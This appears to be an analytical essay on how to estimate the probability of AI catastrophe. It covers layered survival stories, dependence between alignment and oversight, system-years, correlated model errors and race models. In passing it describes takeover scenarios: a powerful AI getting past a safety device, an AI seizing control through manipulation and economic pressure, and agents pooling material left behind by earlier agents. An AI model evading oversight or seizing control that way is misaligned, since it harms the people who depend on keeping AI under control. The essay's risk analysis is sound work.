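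Those arguments suggest that some layers are less like pumps than they appear. The cultural plateau, for example, would be enough to save humanity, but it requires several things to go right. Decision-makers must accept that AI is extremely dangerous, judge the danger greater than the benefits, and get rival countries to cooperate. The ban must also last for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. The plateau could also come about in more than one way, such as through public debate or a frightening accident.

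Alignment has a similar weakness, because a single harmless AI is not enough to ensure survival. An AI with no interest in humanity might leave people alone, but its developers would gain nothing from it and would go back to building more useful systems, which might be dangerous.

The answer also depends on what counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI systems rule the world but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. If the permanent loss of human control is itself a catastrophe, alignment has to achieve more and is therefore less likely to succeed.

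### When one layer depends on another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but questions the moderate optimist's 50 per cent for every layer. He adapts an analogy from Cappelen and colleagues about someone stranded on an island, hoping that one of two companies will send a boat. If each company has an independent 50 per cent chance of sending one, the chance that neither does is 25 per cent. But suppose the second company often learns about castaways from the first company's crews. If the first sends no boat, the second is less likely to send one, so the chance of staying stranded is higher than 25 per cent.

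Grossi thinks oversight depends on alignment in much the same way, because people will probably use AI to watch over AI. He divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, the methods that rely on it fail too. Oversight's chance of success then falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the risk becomes:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.09375, or about 9.4 per cent

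Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33 per cent, but going from 6.25 to 9.375 is an increase of 50 per cent. (The added risk is a third of the *new* figure, which may be where his number comes from.)

He then adds a second overlap. A ban on powerful AI would also be a crude form of oversight, so he divides oversight into three equally likely kinds, which rely on alignment, on a ban, or on neither. If alignment and a ban both fail, only the third kind can still work. Its chance is a third of 50 per cent, or 16.7 per cent, so the risk rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.833, or 10.4 per cent.

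The correction goes in the right direction for anyone whose 50 per cent was a general estimate of how well oversight would work, but it is unnecessary for someone who has already allowed for the failure of the other layers, as the formula requires. Its size is fairly arbitrary because it depends on how we divide up the methods. If there were three equally likely kinds of oversight and only one relied on aligned AI, the risk would be 8.3 per cent. Grossi acknowledges that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely is controversial.

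The 9.4 per cent figure also conflicts with his assumption that aligned AI would always provide successful oversight. Once both plateaus have failed, alignment succeeds half the time, so oversight provided by aligned AI would too. That accounts for oversight's entire 50 per cent chance of success, so oversight could never succeed without alignment, and the risk would be 12.5 per cent. The risk is 9.4 per cent only if aligned AI provides successful oversight about half the time.

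Attempts to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. In a scenario from Grossi, a frightening accident leads governments to cut funding for AI research. Powerful AI still arrives, but more slowly and mostly by improving itself, and people understand it less well than they otherwise would. Suppose that the technical plateau and alignment have no chance of success, and that oversight has a 50 per cent chance if nobody tries to ban AI. An attempted ban has a 30 per cent chance of working, but if it fails, oversight's chance falls to 30 per cent. The risk is 50 per cent without the attempt and 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, with it, so the extra layer makes almost no difference despite its 30 per cent chance of working.

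The opposite can also happen. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Correct conditional probabilities would account for such effects.

### Ways to survive that nobody has listed

A list of survival stories, like a list of routes to catastrophe, may be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers could add a layer for "other survival stories", but Grossi argues that nobody can give it a sensible number. If the extra layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25 to 3.1 per cent. If it contains four separate stories with a 50 per cent chance each, the risk falls to 0.39 per cent. Grossi concludes that we can't state the overall risk as a number or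 even a range, only what it would be given some assumption about the unknown stories.

That goes too far, because the fall to 0.39 per cent requires four unknown ways to survive, each as likely to work as alignment, even after all the known ways have failed. Few people would believe that without evidence. If we gave all the unknown ways together a 20 per cent chance of working, the risk would fall only from 6.25 to 5 per cent. Grossi does show that any estimate needs an explicit assumption about these unknown ways.

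The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly objected that the four-layer method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because it omits a story in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add this as a fifth story and accept that their figure is an upper limit, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare this to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If the list of reasons for staying away includes illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd for the friend to be absent for some other reason.

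However, people have experience of friends missing parties but not of civilisations dealing with superhuman AI. Even the car mechanics in the fault-tree study, who had years of experience, made too little allowance for causes missing from the diagram. Cappelen and colleagues may be making the same mistake about ways to survive. Their figure is also an upper limit only if they have not overestimated the protection from the layers they did list.

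### A model that could hold both pictures

In 2023, a group of researchers turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model, using software called Analytica. Users choose a probability for each premise and can compare their result with those of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, whose median estimate was about 9 per cent. They can also add broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of extinction have been wrong, and choose how much weight to give them relative to the six premises.

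The model contains only Carlsmith's chain, in which catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so users can't weigh it against the view that survival requires many things to go right. The researchers thought people should be uncertain about which view is correct. They suggested building a second model, in which survival depends on technical alignment, good deployment decisions and coordination between developers, and comparing the two.

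They did use the existing model to show how the choice can mislead. When they increased the uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's estimates, the median risk fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. If survival had needed six successes, the same change would have raised the median risk. In both cases the average risk would have stayed nearly the same, as it did in Bates's survey.

The researchers also gave an argument for each picture. The first is that humanity has survived earlier dangers without a complete plan, and a list of essential tasks ignores the possibility that it will muddle through again. The second is that many organisations are developing powerful AI, and if a mistake by any one of them could be fatal, all of them have to avoid it. The second argument is persuasive only to people who expect that such a mistake could not be contained.

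Participants in a workshop on the model thought Carlsmith's chain was biased towards optimism, because it makes survival look easier than it may be. For example, the stage in which an AI causes a trillion dollars of damage may not be necessary, since an AI could take control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. But the participants did not want to replace the chain with an equally biased list of things that must go right, and recommended balancing the two.

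Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent chance to the picture in which any one of four layers would save humanity, and a 40 per cent chance to the picture in which survival needs all three of Soares's illustrative conditions. The risk is 6.25 per cent in the first picture and 77.5 per cent in the second, so the overall risk is (0.6 × 0.0625) + (0.4 × 0.775) = 0.3475, or about 35 per cent. Moving ten percentage points of confidence from the second picture to the first lowers this to 28 per cent. Making the four layers so reliable that the first picture carried no risk would lower it only to 31 per cent.

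## What changes with many AI systems and many years?

The calculations with five premises gave each premise a single probability, as if one AI system had one chance to go wrong. In practice, many organisations will run many systems for many years, so there will be many chances for something to go wrong. Kitchen fires are similar. A pan of oil will burn down a particular flat tonight only if somebody leaves it on the heat, goes out, and has a smoke alarm with a dead battery. The city will have a fire if that conjunction occurs in any one of its half a million flats, which makes a fire somewhere in the city a disjunction.

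The same applies to a chain of premises about AI:

(system 1 meets every premise) OR (system 2 meets every premise) OR (system 3 meets every premise) OR ...

Each system also adds a new chance of catastrophe every year it runs. Suppose that each of the five premises has a 25 per cent chance of holding for a given system in a given year, and that they are independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 per cent. That is small for one system in one year, but the chance of it happening at least once grows with the number of systems and the years they run.

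A catastrophe still requires the premises to hold for the same system at the same time. Over a thousand such chances, each premise will almost certainly hold for some system at some time, but a flawless system with huge affordances and a flawed one confined to a chat window don't together cause a catastrophe. The exception is when systems can pool what they have. Some of OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

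### One average rate, three answers

Call one system running for one year a *system-year*, so that 100 systems running for ten years make 1,000 system-years. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.632, or about 63 per cent

But the chances might not be independent. Perhaps all the systems share one design, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of being fatal and is otherwise harmless. The probability of catastrophe over all 1,000 system-years is then 0.1 per cent, and running more systems would not raise it.

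Or perhaps nobody knows how dangerous AI is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that we live in a world where the rate is 1 per cent per system-year, and a 90 per cent chance that there is no danger at all. The average rate is again 0.1 per cent, but the probability of catastrophe is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.099996, or about 10 per cent

To see how one average can give three answers, imagine 1,000 possible futures with 1,000 system-years in each. That makes a million system-years, of which 1,000 are fatal, meaning that they would cause a catastrophe if nothing had caused one already. What differs is how those 1,000 are distributed:

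| Assumption | Futures with a catastrophe, out of 1,000 | Average number of fatal system-years in each of those futures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 632 | 1.6 |
| One shared fate | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% chance of a dangerous world | 100 | 10 |

A future can be ruined only once, so any fatal system-years after the first make no difference. A given number of fatal system-years therefore ruins fewer futures when more of them are concentrated in the same futures.

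The average number of failures is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, it gives an average of one harmful answer a day, and the probability of at least one is 63 per cent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example but gives the probability as approximately 1, which is the average number.

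*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the independent version to estimate how long a civilisation will last if many people can destroy it. If *E* independent people or groups each have a probability *P* of destroying it in any year, the chance of surviving for *y* years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. Sotos notes that *E* could include machine intelligences. With 100 AI systems, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the civilisation in any year, the median is about seven years.

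Sotos adds that survival becomes less likely if *P* varies around the same average, which is true when the variation is between independent actors. Two actors with a 10 per cent chance each leave an 81 per cent chance of survival, while one with no chance and one with 20 per cent leave 80 per cent. But if the uncertainty is about a rate that all the actors share, survival becomes more likely. In the example with the dangerous world, its chance rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

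Shared uncertainty also means that we can learn from a record without catastrophes. Suppose that 100 system-years have passed without one. If we knew that the rate was 0.1 per cent and the chances independent, we would learn nothing from this, and the risk over the remaining 900 system-years would still be 59 per cent. If we instead began with a 10 per cent chance of being in the dangerous world, that chance would now be about 4 per cent, and so would the remaining risk. However, only years in which systems could have caused a catastrophe count towards such a record, so a safe decade of chatbots with little ability to act in the world is little evidence about systems that run power grids.

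The answer also depends on what counts as one system. Ten thousand copies of a model complete 1,000 system-years in about five weeks. Anyone who estimates a 0.1 per cent risk for a company's AI as a whole, then applies it to each copy, will greatly overestimate the total risk. Splitting one stage of a chain into several can similarly distort the product of the stages' probabilities.

### More developers, or more of the same?

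Carlsmith explains how decisions that each look acceptable can add up to a large risk over time and across many companies. One company's decision to release a system may add very little danger, and the company gets the profit while everyone shares the risk. A calculation that treats each system in each year separately still leaves out catastrophes of the kind Kasirzadeh describes, which many systems cause jointly.

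The number of developers matters because they will differ. Carlsmith expects that once some can build powerful planning systems, more and more will be able to, unless people prevent it. Some will be overconfident about safety, and others will care more about profit or be under less pressure from regulators. Suppose ten developers each have a 95 per cent chance of recognising that a certain kind of system is too dangerous to release. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If all ten rely on the same safety test, and so are right or wrong together, the chance is 5 per cent.

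Carlsmith points out that safety can be correlated across developers even if they never coordinate, for instance because safe systems are easy or hard for everybody to build. Extra developers add no risk if every system is safe by default, but if safety takes caution, each new developer is another who might not be cautious enough. He also warns against assuming that competition always rewards carelessness. Drug companies compete to be first too, but regulation, legal liability and market pressure have kept their standards from collapsing.

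There are practical reasons to expect AI systems to be alike. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of a few models. Rivals tend to imitate methods that have worked, and developers use one generation of models to help build the next. But companies give their copies further training for different jobs, which may change how they behave.

Models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations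 of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

These figures don't have a single correct interpretation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on which models and questions researchers include, and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. For example, if a question has one especially plausible wrong answer, even models with nothing in common might give it.

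In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, similarity between language models made applicants much less likely to get at least one interview. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, because the models tended to reject the same people. That is about sixty times the share expected from independent rankings.

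Chances can also vary from one situation to another. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models, taking one answer to each and then sampling 10,000 more. With the model Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. If every request had carried a 0.3 per cent risk on every try, nearly all of them would have produced one. Instead, the risk was concentrated in a minority of requests. (The comparison is rough, because the single answer was the model's most likely one and not a random sample.)

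Small tests can miss a rare failure that becomes likely in wide use. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures. It measures how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolates from the riskiest ones. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that people will use the model in much the same way as the testers did. The results also cover only bad answers, and much more would have to go wrong for a bad answer to lead to a catastrophe.

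Similar systems provide fewer separate chances of failure, but each failure may be more likely to end in catastrophe. If one system goes wrong, a thousand sound ones may help people contain it, but if they all have the same fault, there may be no sound ones left to help. The rate per system-year may therefore not stay at 0.1 per cent as the systems become more alike.

### Bates's race between danger and protection

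A fixed chain also ignores the order of events. Bates compares a chain like Carlsmith's to a hurdles race with one runner, who has some probability of clearing each hurdle and who destroys humanity on reaching the finish. It makes no difference how long the runner takes. In what he calls a race to the end of humanity, Bates adds competitors, and the first to finish decides the outcome:

- out-of-control AI, which has to clear Carlsmith's hurdles;
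- alignment, meaning a solution so good that it removes the risk of out-of-control AI completely;
- any other catastrophe, such as an asteroid, a permanent dictatorship or the deliberate misuse of AI.

He kept the probability of each step at the average from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, so that only the treatment of time would change. He then drew the dates at random from the survey answers and ran the race thousands of times. Out-of-control AI won 6.7 per cent of the races, about a third less than the 9.8 per cent risk in the fixed chain.

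The fall comes from uncertainty about the dates. The survey's median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. About a fifth of the answers put alignment first, and a calculation that uses only the medians leaves out that possibility.

As a simplified example, suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and protection in 2050, 2060 or 2070. The middle date for the danger is still five years before the middle date for protection. But if the two dates are independent, protection comes first in three of the nine combinations, which removes a third of the risk.

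This depends heavily on the dates being independent. If faster AI research brings both dates forward by the same amount, the only possible pairs are 2045 and 2050, 2055 and 2060, and 2065 and 2070. Protection then always comes five years too late, so it removes none of the risk. Bates's random draws can leave out this kind of link between dates, as they can between the stages of his other model.

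Bates also assumes that alignment happens all at once and ends the danger for good. He acknowledges that it may take several steps, or depend more on money or expertise than on time. Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the steps in the chain, in which case the race counts that possibility twice. The fall in risk from AI overstates how much safer humanity is, because in some of the races another catastrophe happens first.

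The length of the race also matters. In Bates's model, inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, because people have longer to find a solution. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a much shorter race, based on a forecasting group's judgement that AI could go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything in 18 months. In that group's example, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control.

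In Gan's model, safety research gradually builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from every later system. The risk could fall to 8 per cent if a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then catches up on development, with a total delay of no more than a year. That figure depends on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the danger.

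### When repetition stops adding risk

Repetition raises the total risk only while each new trial has some chance of ending in catastrophe. If systems never have large affordances, running a million of them for a century doesn't increase the risk.

If the chance of catastrophe in each trial stays above some fixed level greater than zero, and the trials are independent, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. At 1 per cent a year, the risk is 63 per cent over a century and more than 99.99 per cent over a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that long-term survival is possible only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough for the risks of all future years to add up to a finite total. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, for example, the chance that catastrophe ever happens is about 18 per cent.

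Repairs after visible but survivable failures can have a similar effect. If near misses in the first 100 system-years lead developers to cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the risk over all 1,000 independent system-years falls from 63 to 17 per cent. Sotos's formula leaves out this kind of learning because it excludes near misses and keeps the rate constant.

Counting system-years is also the wrong method if the danger comes mainly from creating more powerful systems. Gan distinguishes the hazard of keeping a system in use, which grows with every month, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises. Slower development means more months of use but doesn't change the hazard of the advance. If most of the danger lies in the advance, running a well-tested model for another year may add less risk than training its successor.
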